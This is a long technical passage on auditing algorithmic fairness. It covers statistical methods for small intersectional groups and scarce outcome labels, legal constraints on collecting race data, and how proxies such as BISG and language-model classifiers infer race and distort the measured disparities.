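Combining attributes quickly produces small groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use diabetes data in which a sample of 5,000 patients includes 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 are over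 80, and six of those 620 are Hispanic.

*Partial pooling* estimates each group's rate from its own data and from other groups' data together. One version, called empirical Bayes, moves each observed rate towards the overall average:

estimate = average + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (observed rate − average).

Here σ² is the sampling variance of the group's rate and τ² is the variance of the true rates across groups, which the auditor estimates from the data. Suppose the true TPRs in the health plan vary around 76% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the model flagged 4 of 10 ill members in one group. The estimate for that group would be about 63% instead of 40%. If the model had flagged 40 of 100, the estimate would be about 46%, since the larger group's own data carry more weight.

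Herlihy and colleagues use a regression to predict a group's rate from its race, age and sex, and from group averages such as the number of earlier hospital visits. The regression also has a term for each combination of race, age and sex. A penalty shrinks all these terms toward zero, and cross-validation sets its strength. The regression returns the raw rates if there is no penalty and nearly the same rate for every group if the penalty is very strong. Across six metrics, the regression and two simpler pooling methods were far more accurate than raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and contained the true value about as often as they should. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) also found that a hierarchical Bayesian regression, which pools data across groups, gave more reliable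 estimates than raw rates.

Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average but adds some bias, which can hide the group an audit is looking for. If the model truly finds only 40% of ill members in the small group above, an estimate of 63% understates the problem by more than half. An auditor should therefore publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimates. Pooling may also fail to help when a metric has too little data. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation across groups in the share of readmitted patients whom the model missed. They attribute this to small samples and warn against reading it as proof of equal performance.

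### Testing many groups at once

An auditor who tests 50 independent groups at the 5% level has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm even if no group differs. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. If the gap between A and B were one of ten comparisons, its corrected interval would run from −3.5 to 43.5 points and would no longer exclude zero. Naming the main comparison before looking at the data is therefore important.

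The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, as "women" and "women under 25" do. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to account for this overlap. They resample the audit data many times and record, each time, the largest amount by which any group's resampled disparity exceeds its original one. The 95th percentile of these amounts gives a margin that covers all the groups together. Without further adjustment this method fails, because the disparities of tiny groups vary so much that they determine the margin for every group. They therefore scale each deviation by group size, with a floor for very small groups, so that larger groups get tighter bounds.

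The guarantee holds only in large samples. In simulations with 100 or 200 cases, bounds with a nominal 90% confidence level held for all groups in 81% to 87% of trials. With 1,600 cases, they held in 88% to 91% of trials.

Cherian and Candès consider a weaker guarantee sufficient for flagging possible problems, since a false alarm does less damage than wrongly certifying fairness. They limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly. Using a 10% limit, they searched the COMPAS data for combinations of race, sex and age whose FPR was at least 5 points above average. The method flagged young Black defendants, but also nearly every other group under 25, which a comparison by race alone would not have revealed. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) develops related tests of whether gaps exceed a chosen tolerance.

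### When outcome labels are scarce

The health plan knows who fell ill, but many auditors have to pay experts to find out. Reading one hospital discharge summary can take ten minutes, and several clinicians often have to agree on what it shows. Suppose the plan also had to rely on expert review and could afford to review only 500 of group B's 2,000 members. A random sample of 500 would include about ten ill people, and the estimated TPR would typically differ from the result of a full review by about 14 percentage points.

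The auditor can do better by reviewing more of the people who are likely to be ill and then reweighting. Suppose 12 of the 16 ill members whom the model missed are among the 278 unflagged members with the highest scores, and the other four are among the remaining 1,600. The auditor reviews all 122 flagged members, all 278 with high scores, and a random 100 of the 1,600, each of whom counts 16 times. The typical error falls to about 9 points. But in roughly three-quarters of such samples, the auditor finds no ill member among the 100, and the estimated TPR is 67%. In most of the others, the auditor finds one, who counts as 16 missed patients and lowers the estimate to 46%. Reviewing only flagged members would be worse, because the auditor would find none of the ill members whom the model missed.

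Ji and colleagues make use of the people nobody has reviewed. Their method has three steps:

1. Use the labelled cases to fit, for each group, a curve that converts the model's score into a probability of being positive. The groups' curves share a common distribution, so a small group borrows from the others.
2. Apply the curve to every unlabelled case.
3. Compute the metric from these probabilities and the known labels, and repeat for many plausible versions of the curve to obtain an interval.

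With a neural network and 200 labelled cases from UCI Adult, the average error in the estimated TPR gap between men and women fell from 16.3 points to 4.3. The error also fell for nearly all the other combinations of data and model. However, the intervals became too narrow as the number of labels grew, probably because the assumed shape of the curve was slightly wrong.

When the outcome is rare, a small error in the curve can cause a large error in the estimated TPR. Group B has 1,878 unflagged members, of whom 16, or 0.9%, are ill. If the curve put their risk half a percentage point too high, it would add about nine false cases to the 16 missed patients, and the estimated TPR would fall from 60% to 49%.

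Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, designed an estimator to guard against this. Within each group, they regress the labelled outcomes on the model's score, its yes-or-no decision and any other useful information, such as age or insurance type. The regression gives each unlabelled person a probability of being positive. The estimated TPR is the sum of these probabilities over flagged people divided by the sum over everyone in the group. Because the regression includes the decision, its predicted number of positives matches the actual number among both flagged and unflagged labelled cases, apart from a small adjustment that stabilises the fit. Errors in the shape of the regression curve therefore cancel out in the TPR as the number of labels grows. In one of their two simulated scenarios, the method of Ji and colleagues was substantially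 biased, while Gao and Gronsbell's was not.

They applied the estimator to a model that identifies depression in intensive-care patients from their discharge summaries. Reviewers had labelled 416 patients, and another 26,925 had no label. For the TPR gap between white and non-white patients, the estimator cut the variance by 64% compared with using the labelled patients alone. This is equivalent to having 2.75 times as many labels and makes the interval about 40% narrower. The variance fell much less for some other metrics, such as negative predictive value, where it fell by only about 9%.

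The estimator requires the labelled cases to be a simple random sample, so an auditor cannot combine it with oversampling unless someone extends it. It also does not help with selective labels, where outcomes are missing because of past decisions. Lower variance is guaranteed only if the regression is correctly specified, although the simulations showed gains even when it was not. Rare outcomes are another difficulty. Depression affected 26% of white and 18% of non-white patients, and the simulated outcomes had a base rate of about 30%, all far above the health plan's 2%. At that rate, a random sample of 416 members would include about eight ill people, with only one or two in group B, too few for any regression to be of much use.

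### Minimum-cell rules

Many audits leave out groups below a certain size. *Same Model, Different People* requires 100 records for a selection rate, and also 30 positives and 30 negatives for error rates. Tomar keeps groups with at least 25 labelled test cases and computes the largest gap among them. These rules prevent undefined rates and reduce the upward bias of the largest gap, but the remaining estimates can still be imprecise. A group with 30 positives and a TPR of 60% has a margin of error of about 18 points.

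For error rates, the minimum should apply to the number of positives or negatives, not the number of people. At a base rate of 2%, a group of 25 people contains 0.5 positives on average, and a group needs about 1,500 people to have an average of 30. Group B in the health plan has 40 positives, so it would meet a minimum of 30. If half of those positives were women, the women and men of group B would have 20 each, and neither subgroup would meet it.

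These rules often exclude the people with the most reason to worry about unfair treatment. In the clinical benchmark that *KAISEN* describes, 54 of 78 subgroups had fewer than 500 test patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. Some auditors merge small groups into an "other" category, but this can average a badly served group with a well served one.

As an alternative, Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard of fairness for small groups. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, even if the model is wrong about every member. The rule also discourages data collection, since a model that passes can fail once the auditor collects data on more members of a group it serves badly. A minimum-cell rule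 creates a similar incentive, because a firm that keeps too few records on a group doesn't have to report on it.

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest testing each group against a fixed standard instead, which makes the burden of proof explicit. Suppose the health plan required a TPR of at least 70% in every group. Group B's one-sided 95% limits are 47% and 73%. The model would pass if the auditor presumed it fair until the data showed otherwise, because the upper limit is above 70%, but it would fail if the auditor required proof of fairness, because the lower limit is below 70%.

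*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends classifying a group that is too small for a firm result as unresolved, not fair. In its experiments, the same 15-point disparity was statistically detectable in about 9% of runs with five cases and 95% with 120. The paper advises auditors to look for other evidence about these groups, such as the features the system uses and documented practice. Fan and Wang's *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) recommends collecting more data when a gap may be important but rests on few positives. If group B had 20 ill women and the model flagged 12 of them, the auditor could report those counts, an interval of 39% to 78% for group B's TPR, and a minimum detectable gap with group A of about 32 points.

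## Obtaining or inferring group membership

The estimates so far assume that the auditor knows each person's group. An auditor can obtain these labels in four ways, listed in order of preference.

| Source of the label | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report when people apply or enrol | Low, where the law allows the question | Some people decline to answer |
| Voluntary survey after the decision | Contacting people and following up | Few people answer, and they may differ from the rest |
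| Linkage to records that hold the attribute | Legal agreements, secure access and matching | Some people have no match or a wrong one |
| Inference from a proxy, such as surname and address | Low | Errors fall more heavily on some groups |

Researchers usually judge the other sources against self-report, but self-reported records can also contain mistakes. Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, combined voter records from three American states, each with its own racial categories, and found that a coding error had dropped 81,042 Native American records from Georgia.

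Voter files are a common source for linkage, although only a few states include race in them. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, linked North Carolina's file to local car-insurance prices. This link covers only registered voters, and the researchers had to drop those with neither race nor ethnicity on record. They also describe a British government proposal for "data intermediaries", trusted third parties that would link the records and run the audit without showing the insurer anyone's group label.

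### What the law allows

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulation *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with some exceptions. Lenders must ask for monitoring information when the applicant's home secures the loan. Any lender may also ask in a "self-test" of its compliance, if it tells applicants that they need not answer and that it may not discriminate based on their answer or refusal. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability*, some lenders to small businesses will have to collect the owners' race, ethnicity and sex, with a compliance date of 1 January 2028.

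Lenders now have less legal reason to audit. In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover *disparate impact*, the harm that a neutral-looking practice does to a protected group. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* gives the rule's effective date as 21 July 2026, and none of the three main changes it lists concerns the ban on asking about race. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact because they remain liable for it under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Two organisations sued over the rule in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them.

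Some insurance regulators have proposed or accepted inferred labels. Xin and colleagues describe a draft rule that Colorado published in September 2023 under a 2021 law against unfair discrimination by insurers' data systems. Under the draft, life insurers would infer applicants' race from their names and addresses every year, then test whether approvals and premiums differed by race. An industry group responded with a more flexible version. In a 2024 circular letter, New York's regulator encourages insurers to test for unequal effects, does not expect them to collect extra data to do so, and accepts group labels inferred by established statistical methods.

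### When people do not answer

Many people don't disclose their group membership even where asking for it is legal. The Paycheck Protection Program lent money to American small businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic, and only about a quarter of its borrowers disclosed their race, according to Chalavadi and colleagues. In the disclosed records that they could use, 49% of borrowers were Black and 38% were white. These records can't show whether the borrowers who didn't disclose their race had a similar make-up.

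Whether missing answers bias an audit depends on why they are missing. Suppose the health plan surveys its members, and 80% of group A reply but only 40% of group B, for reasons unrelated to illness or to the model. The estimated TPR for each group is still right on average. However, the auditor has only about 16 ill members of group B instead of 40, and the model's TPR for the whole plan appears to be 77.8% instead of 76% because group A is overrepresented.

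The bias is more serious if the decision affects who replies. Suppose 75% of the ill members whom the model flagged reply, because they are grateful for their early treatment, but only 25% of those it missed do. In group B, 18 of the 24 flagged members and 4 of the 16 missed members reply, so the TPR appears to be 82%, compared with 92% in group A. The measured gap is about 10 points, half the true one, even though flagged and missed members replied at the same rates in both groups.

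| What affects whether a person replies | TPR and FPR | PPV | Selection rate and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | Unbiased | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Group and outcome | Unbiased | Can be biased | Can be biased |
| Group and decision | Can be biased | Unbiased | Can be biased |
| Outcome and decision together | Can be biased | Can be biased | Can be biased |

An auditor who knows everyone's decision and outcome can partly correct for this. In the example, 75% of flagged ill members and 25% of missed ones replied, so the plan counts each flagged member's reply 1.33 times and each missed member's reply 4 times. Group B's 18 replies from flagged members then count as 24, and its 4 from missed members count as 16, which restores the TPR of 60%. The correction would fail if missed members of B were especially unwilling to reply, because the plan cannot calculate response rates by group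 without the labels it is trying to collect.

### How BISG works

Regulators can infer race where lenders are not allowed to ask for it. In 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice accused the car-loan company Ally of racial discrimination. The case led to a $98 million settlement that rested partly on Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), according to *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023). Similar cases against other car lenders followed until 2016. Critics questioned whether inferred race was reliable enough to support such large penalties.

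BISG gives each person a probability of belonging to each racial group:

P(group | surname, address) = P(group | surname) × P(address | group) / (the sum of the same product over all groups).

The calculation has three steps:

1. Look up the surname in a census table to find what share of its bearers belong to each group.
2. Use census counts to find what share of each group's national population lives in the person's neighbourhood.
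3. Multiply the two figures for each group, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

The surname table comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), which lists about 156,600 surnames, each held by at least 100 people.

Suppose a surname's bearers are half A and half B, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.1% of all members of A in the country and 0.4% of all members of B. The probability that a resident with this surname belongs to A is

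0.5 × 0.001 / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.004) = 20%.

If A makes up 80% of the country and B 20%, as in the health plan, this neighbourhood is half A and half B. People with this surname are also evenly split. B's share of each is higher than its 20% share of the country, so the surname and the neighbourhood are each evidence for B, and BISG combines them to give a 20% probability that the person belongs to A.

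Multiplying the two figures is valid only if surname and address are independent given race. For example, white people named Smith must be as likely to live in any given area as other white people.

BIFSG adds the first name by multiplying each group's product by P(first name | group). If the resident's first name is twice as common in A as in B, the odds of belonging to A rise from 1:4 to 2:4, and the probability rises from 20% to 33%. The method also requires first names to be independent of surnames and addresses within each racial group. Chalavadi and colleagues cite a test on 279,000 mortgage applications in which adding first names raised the correlation between inferred and reported race from 0.71 to 0.75 for Black applicants, and from 0.82 to 0.84 on average across groups. BIFSG became easier to use in April 2026, when the Census Bureau published first names by race. *Most Common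 First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) describes this as the bureau's first data on first names since 1990.

### Where BISG fails

Relatives often share a surname and live near each other, and nationalities within a racial category tend to cluster geographically. Both patterns break the independence assumption. For example, Greengard and Gelman note that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. To isolate the effect of breaking the assumption, they computed BISG's inputs from the same voter files on which they tested it, so that the inputs were exact. BISG still underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of Florida's counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of them.

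Their remedy is *raking*, which rescales the estimates until they match known totals. They took the number of voters with each surname in each county from voter files, and each state's racial make-up from a national survey. In a separate test with census-based inputs, raking cut the average error from 10% to 4% in Florida and from 7% to 3% in North Carolina. An auditor already knows the names and addresses in the audited population, but would need a reliable estimate of its racial make-up.

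BISG's six racial categories are also coarse. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) points out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to have a high income and live in the eastern United States. An audit with a single "Asian" category could therefore miss a disparity that affects only people of Vietnamese descent. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) notes the same criticism.

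Census data also introduce errors. They undercount minorities, go out of date as people move, and contain noise that the Census Bureau adds to protect privacy. The noise is large enough to make some counts in the name tables negative before the Bureau cleans them. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), such data problems lead to misclassification strongly correlated with race.

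The audited population may also have a different racial make-up from the country. McCartan and colleagues advise replacing the national shares with those of the audited population, if the auditor knows them. If B made up 40% of the people in an audit instead of 20%, the 20% probability in the example above would fall to about 9%.

About 10% of Americans have a surname that is too rare for the census table. Some BISG software gives them no result, and some uses only the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) examined two million voters in Florida and North Carolina. Hispanic voters made up 31% of those with unlisted surnames and 10% of those with listed ones.

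BISG's errors also vary with income. Earlier research found that BISG tends to misclassify members of minorities as white if they live in wealthy neighbourhoods. Dasanaike and Imai attribute this largely to unlisted surnames, because better estimates for those surnames weakened the pattern among voters who have them. But unlisted surnames can't be the whole explanation, because Chalavadi and colleagues tested BISG only on people with listed surnames and found that its error rate still varied with neighbourhood income, most of all for Black voters.

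### Newer classifiers

Dasanaike and Imai keep the BISG formula but fill in the missing surnames. They use a language model to convert each name into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that similar names have similar numbers. They then train a neural network to predict race from the embeddings. The best version used full names and was trained on data from two million voters in four other Southern states. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, it cut the average error in the estimated Hispanic share of a neighbourhood from 12.2 to 3.0 percentage points. The improvement across all voters was small because most have listed surnames.

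STRATA instead uses a neural network trained on the letters of a name and neighbourhood data. In a test on 981,288 voters, it labelled 17.8% of non-white voters as white, compared with 28.0% for BISG. STRATA's developers ran this test themselves, on voters from the three states that supplied most of its training data. They also retracted an earlier figure of 41.8% for BISG, which came from a different experiment.

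General-purpose language models can classify names by race without special training. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) gave six models the full names and counties of 20,000 voters and asked for each voter's race. The table shows the share of each group that the best of these models and three other methods labelled correctly when each voter was assigned to the most likely group.

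| Method | Voters tested | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISG, by county (Dasanaike) | Florida | 86.8% | 48.8% | 88.8% | 48.5% |
| BISG, by county (Dasanaike) | North Carolina | 85.0% | 53.1% | 77.0% | 60.5% |
| BIFSG, by postal area (Xin and colleagues) | North Carolina | 91.0% | 64.7% | 79.5% | 56.9% |
| STRATA (Chalavadi and colleagues) | Florida, Georgia, North Carolina | 95.2% | 79.7% | 88.4% | 70.6% |
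| Gemini 3 Flash (Dasanaike) | Florida | 88.4% | 81.7% | 92.3% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Dasanaike) | North Carolina | 84.4% | 80.0% | 84.9% | 84.5% |

The comparison somewhat favors the language model, because BISG was given only surnames and usually works with much smaller areas than counties. In Florida, when Dasanaike gave Gemini 3 Flash only the surname and county, its average across the four groups fell from 83.8% to 76.0%, compared with 68.2% for BISG. About half of its advantage there therefore came from first and middle names.

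Results also depended heavily on the model, and the weakest one correctly labelled only 43.1% of Florida's Black voters. In one Florida sample, overall accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 81.3% depending on the wording of the request. North Carolina's voter file is freely available online, so the models' training data may have included it. In Lebanon, where Dasanaike tested religious sect instead of race, Gemini 3 Flash identified 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 12.2% of Roman Catholics, whose names may resemble those of other Christians.

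A single label for each person also hides how uncertain the classification is. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) uses a language model only to list typical names for each group, then uses geography to turn the lists into probabilities. The lists alone would be misleading. For example, the list of Asian surnames included "Lee", but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black.

The method sorts names into clusters and compares how common each cluster is in areas with different proportions of A and B. Suppose 0.19% of residents have names from one cluster in an area that is 10% B, and 0.55% do in an area that is 50% B. If the names are equally common within each group everywhere, 0.1% of A and 1% of B must have them. These frequencies can then replace the census surname table. The method performed about as well as BISG on American voter files and also worked on Lebanese ones,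 but it still requires names and addresses to be independent within each group.

### Checking a proxy

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a proxy is good enough for an audit. A proxy that put every member of the health plan in group A would be 80% accurate. In Xin and colleagues' data, BIFSG labelled 81% of voters correctly but classified 32% of Black voters as white. Accuracy figures for each group can also mislead. The 73.9% that Xin and colleagues report for Black voters is the share of people labelled Black who were Black. BIFSG correctly labelled only 64.7% of Black voters.

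A better test is calibration, applied here to the probability of belonging to a group rather than the risk of an outcome. The auditor collects self-reports from a random sample of the audited population, sorts the sample by predicted probability, and compares the predictions with the self-reports. The probabilities should also add up to the group's estimated size. If the probabilities of belonging to B add up to 1,600 across the health plan but the survey estimate is 2,000 members, the proxy undercounts the group by a fifth.

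Well-calibrated probabilities can lose their accuracy when an auditor converts them into single labels. Chasalow and colleagues assigned each Florida voter to the most likely race under BISG and overestimated the white share by 5.8 percentage points. When they averaged the probabilities instead, they underestimated the share by 1.4 points.

Calibration has to be checked on the audited population, because it may not carry over from another one. For instance, Dasanaike and Imai's full-name model did less well for Hispanic voters in Florida, where they make up a larger share of the population than in the four states used for training.

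Calibration must also hold among the people used to compute the chosen metric. For the health plan's TPR, these are the 200 ill members. Their probabilities of belonging to group B should add up to 24 among the 152 whom the model flagged and to 16 among the 48 whom it missed. If they added up to 28 and 12, the total of 40 would still be right, but group B's TPR would appear to be 70% instead of 60%. Dasanaike and Imai consider calibration among people with unlisted surnames of less interest because few researchers study them separately. Calibration within subsets matters more in an audit of rare outcomes, where a metric such as TPR depends on a small subset.

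When positives are this rare, asking them which group they belong to may be easier than validating a proxy. To compute the TPR gap, the plan needs group labels only for the 200 positives among its 10,000 members. If nearly all 200 replied to a survey, the auditor would not need a proxy for that metric.

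## How inferred group labels distort a measured gap

Proxies such as BISG put some people in the wrong group, and these mistakes change any gap an auditor computes from the labels. The gap shrinks by a predictable amount if the mistakes are unrelated to the decision under audit, but it can shrink, grow or reverse if they are related.

### Random mistakes shrink the gap

Suppose the health plan's records mislabel a random 10% of each group as members of the other. On average, 16 of A's 160 ill members are then labeled B, and 4 of B's 40 are labeled A.

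| Recorded group | Ill members | Flagged | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 144 from A, 4 from B | 115.2 + 2.4 = 117.6 | 79.5% |
| B | 36 from B, 16 from A | 21.6 + 12.8 = 34.4 | 66.2% |

The measured gap falls from 20 points to 13.3, almost entirely because group B's measured TPR rises. The 16 mislabeled people from the larger group make up 31% of recorded group B, while the 4 from the smaller group make up only 3% of recorded group A.

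*Noise-tolerant fair classification* proves a general rule for random mistakes:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − α − β),

where α and β are the shares of each recorded group that belong to the other. For the health plan, this gives 20 × (1 − 4/148 − 16/52) = 13.3. An auditor who knows α and β can therefore undo the shrinkage. For a TPR gap, both shares must refer to the positives, and for a selection-rate gap they must refer to everyone.

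The same 10% error does more damage when one group is very small.

| B's share of ill members | Share of recorded B that belongs to A | Measured gap (true gap 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 16.0 |
| 20% | 31% | 13.3 |
| 5% | 68% | 6.3 |
| 1% | 92% | 1.6 |

The rule also works when the two groups have different error rates. In the North Carolina voter data that Xin and colleagues used, BIFSG classified 32% of Black voters as white and 7% of white voters as Black. If groups B and A had those error rates, respectively, the health plan's gap would be 12.8 points.

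Random mistakes can't create a gap where none exists, and they can't reverse one unless α and β add up to more than 100%. They can still mislead an auditor about how certain the measured gap is. In the 10% example, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to 27.7 points, so the auditor could no longer rule out a gap of zero. In a plan ten times as large, the interval would run from 8.7 to 17.9 points and exclude the true gap of 20.

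Even a perfect model of names and addresses would shrink the measured gap somewhat. Chasalow and colleagues consider a classifier that uses the exact probability of each group for every surname in an area to assign each person to the more likely group. Within that area, the measured gap shrinks in proportion to α + β if people of the same race have the same average outcome regardless of surname. But most audits cover many areas, and outcomes often differ between them.

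### Thresholded and weighted estimators

*Differential error* is label error whose rate depends on the group, the outcome or the prediction. Address-based proxies often produce it, because a person's neighbourhood affects both their inferred race and their chance of getting a loan. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) analysed how such errors affect two ways of computing a gap from proxy probabilities.

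To compute the *thresholded estimator*, the auditor chooses a threshold of at least 50%, assigns each person to the group whose probability exceeds it, and drops anyone with no such group. The auditor then compares the groups' rates as if the assigned labels were true.

The *weighted estimator* counts each person in every group, in proportion to the probabilities:

estimated rate for group u = Σ P(u | Zᵢ) × Yᵢ / Σ P(u | Zᵢ).

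Here Zᵢ is person i's proxy information, and Yᵢ is 1 if the person received the favourable decision and 0 if not. Someone with a 70% probability of belonging to A counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lender that serves two neighbourhoods.

| Neighbourhood | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 applicants, 70% approved | 30 applicants, 80% approved | 100 applicants, 73% approved |
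| Low income | 30 applicants, 20% approved | 70 applicants, 30% approved | 100 applicants, 27% approved |
| Both | 100 applicants, 55% approved | 100 applicants, 45% approved | 200 applicants, 50% approved |

The true gap is 10 points in favour of A, even though members of B do better than members of A in the same neighbourhood. An auditor who knows only the addresses would give every applicant in the high-income neighbourhood a 70% probability of belonging to A, and every applicant in the other neighbourhood a 30% probability.

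With a threshold of 50%, the auditor labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as A and everyone in the low-income neighbourhood as B. The thresholded gap is 73 − 27 = 46 points. The weighted estimator puts A's approval rate at 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27 = 59.2% and B's at 0.3 × 73 + 0.7 × 27 = 40.8%, for a gap of 18.4 points. Both estimates are larger than the true gap, but the auditor could not tell this from the neighbourhood totals, because many different true gaps would produce the same totals.

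### Differences within and between areas

The weighted estimator has a single source of bias. As the data grow, its error for group u's rate approaches

−E[Cov(1{G = u}, Y | Z)] / P(G = u),

where G is a person's true group and 1{G = u} equals 1 for members of u and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is positive if members of u do better than other people with the same proxy information, and negative if they do worse. E averages it over all values of the proxy.

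In the lending example, members of A do 10 points worse than their neighbours, so the covariance in each neighbourhood is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.10) = −0.021. Dividing by A's 50% share of applicants and reversing the sign gives an error of +4.2 points for A. The error for B is −4.2 points, so the gap is 8.4 points too large.

The weighted estimator in effect treats everyone in a neighbourhood as having the neighbourhood's average chance of approval, so it misses any difference between neighbours. It is correct if group and decision are unrelated among people with the same proxy information. Chen and colleagues note that this must hold if the proxy includes every input to an automated decision, because people with identical inputs then get identical decisions. McCartan and colleagues prove that if one group does better at every combination of surname and address, the weighted estimator underestimates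 how well that group does relative to the other.

The thresholded estimator is also affected by differences between areas. In the example, it wrongly counts 30 members of B from the high-income neighbourhood as A, and leaves out 30 members of A from the low-income one. The people it adds have an approval rate of 80%, and the people it leaves out have a rate of 20%. This 60-point difference has two parts:

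- **Between areas:** members of A are approved 70% of the time in the high-income neighbourhood but 20% of the time in the low-income one, a difference of 50 points.
- **Within areas:** in the high-income neighbourhood, members of B are approved 80% of the time and members of A 70%, a difference of 10 points.

Exchanging these 30 people raises A's apparent rate by 18 points, and the opposite exchange lowers B's by 18. The thresholded gap is therefore 36 points too large. Differences between the neighbourhoods account for 30 of those points, and differences within them account for the other 6.

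The table compares this policy with three others in the same neighbourhoods. Chen and colleagues also describe one of the three, in which only income matters. The other two are further invented cases.

| Lending policy | High-income approval (A, B) | Low-income approval (A, B) | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only income matters | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
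| B does better than its neighbours | 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| A does better than its neighbours | 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |
| Only group matters | 70%, 50% | 70%, 50% | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

When approval depends only on group and not on neighbourhood, the labelling mistakes are random with respect to the decision within each group. The thresholded gap then follows the earlier rule, which gives 20 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.3) = 8 points. The estimate can also have the wrong sign. If the lender approved 60% of A and 80% of B in the high-income neighbourhood, and 20% of A and 40% of B in the other, the true gap would be 4 points in favour of B, but the thresholded estimate would be 32 points in favour of A.

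Dropping uncertain cases can distort a gap even if every remaining label is right. Suppose group B has 40 ill members in the health plan, and the model's TPR is 50% for the 20 who live in segregated areas and 70% for the 20 who live in mixed areas, or 60% overall. With a high threshold, only the 20 in segregated areas might be labeled, and group B's TPR would appear to be 50%. If group A's TPR remained 80%, the measured gap would be 30 points instead of 20.

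### Tests against self-reported race

American lenders must report the race of mortgage applicants, so Chen and colleagues could compare both estimators with the true gaps. Using about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012, they inferred race only from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, a small statistical area. The thresholded estimator overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while the weighted estimator understated them.

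In the lending example, most people lived in tracts where white applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, so the weighted estimate of the gap was too small. The thresholded estimate was too large because it took its Black and Hispanic samples from tracts where each group predominated, and Black and Hispanic applicants in those tracts had lower approval rates than those living elsewhere. This effect outweighed the differences between neighbours.

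The overstatement generally grew with the threshold. The thresholded estimator dropped 6.5% of applicants at a 50% threshold and 63% at a 90% threshold. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low threshold is better, because the smaller error came from two biases that happened to offset each other. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who lived in more mixed areas, the thresholded estimator overstated or understated the gap depending on the threshold, while the weighted estimator understated it only slightly.

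Chen and colleagues suggest that differences between areas also explain why earlier studies using BISG overstated gaps in lending. However, their own test used no surnames, and thresholding has understated gaps in other outcomes. McCartan and colleagues applied BISG to one million North Carolina voters and measured the gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) compares several race classifiers on 19,998 North Carolina voters. In the table, "single labels" means each voter was assigned to one group, usually the most likely.

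| Voters | Gap | Reported race | Single labels | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Democratic registration, Black minus white | 54.6 points | 32.5 | 24.1 |
| 19,998 | Democratic registration, Black minus white | 52.9 points | 18.5 to 33.8 | 10.3 to 22.2 |
| 19,998 | Average age, white minus Black | 4.3 years | 1.2 to 10.3 | 0.5 to 3.3 |

Both methods understated the registration gap by a wide margin, probably because Black and white voters in the same area often register differently, which makes this outcome more like the lending policy where only group matters. The true gap was above both the thresholded and weighted estimates here, but between them for the mortgage gaps between white and Black applicants, so an auditor can't assume that the two estimates bracket the truth. The weighted estimator's bias is easier to reason about, as Chen and colleagues argue, but not necessarily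 smaller.

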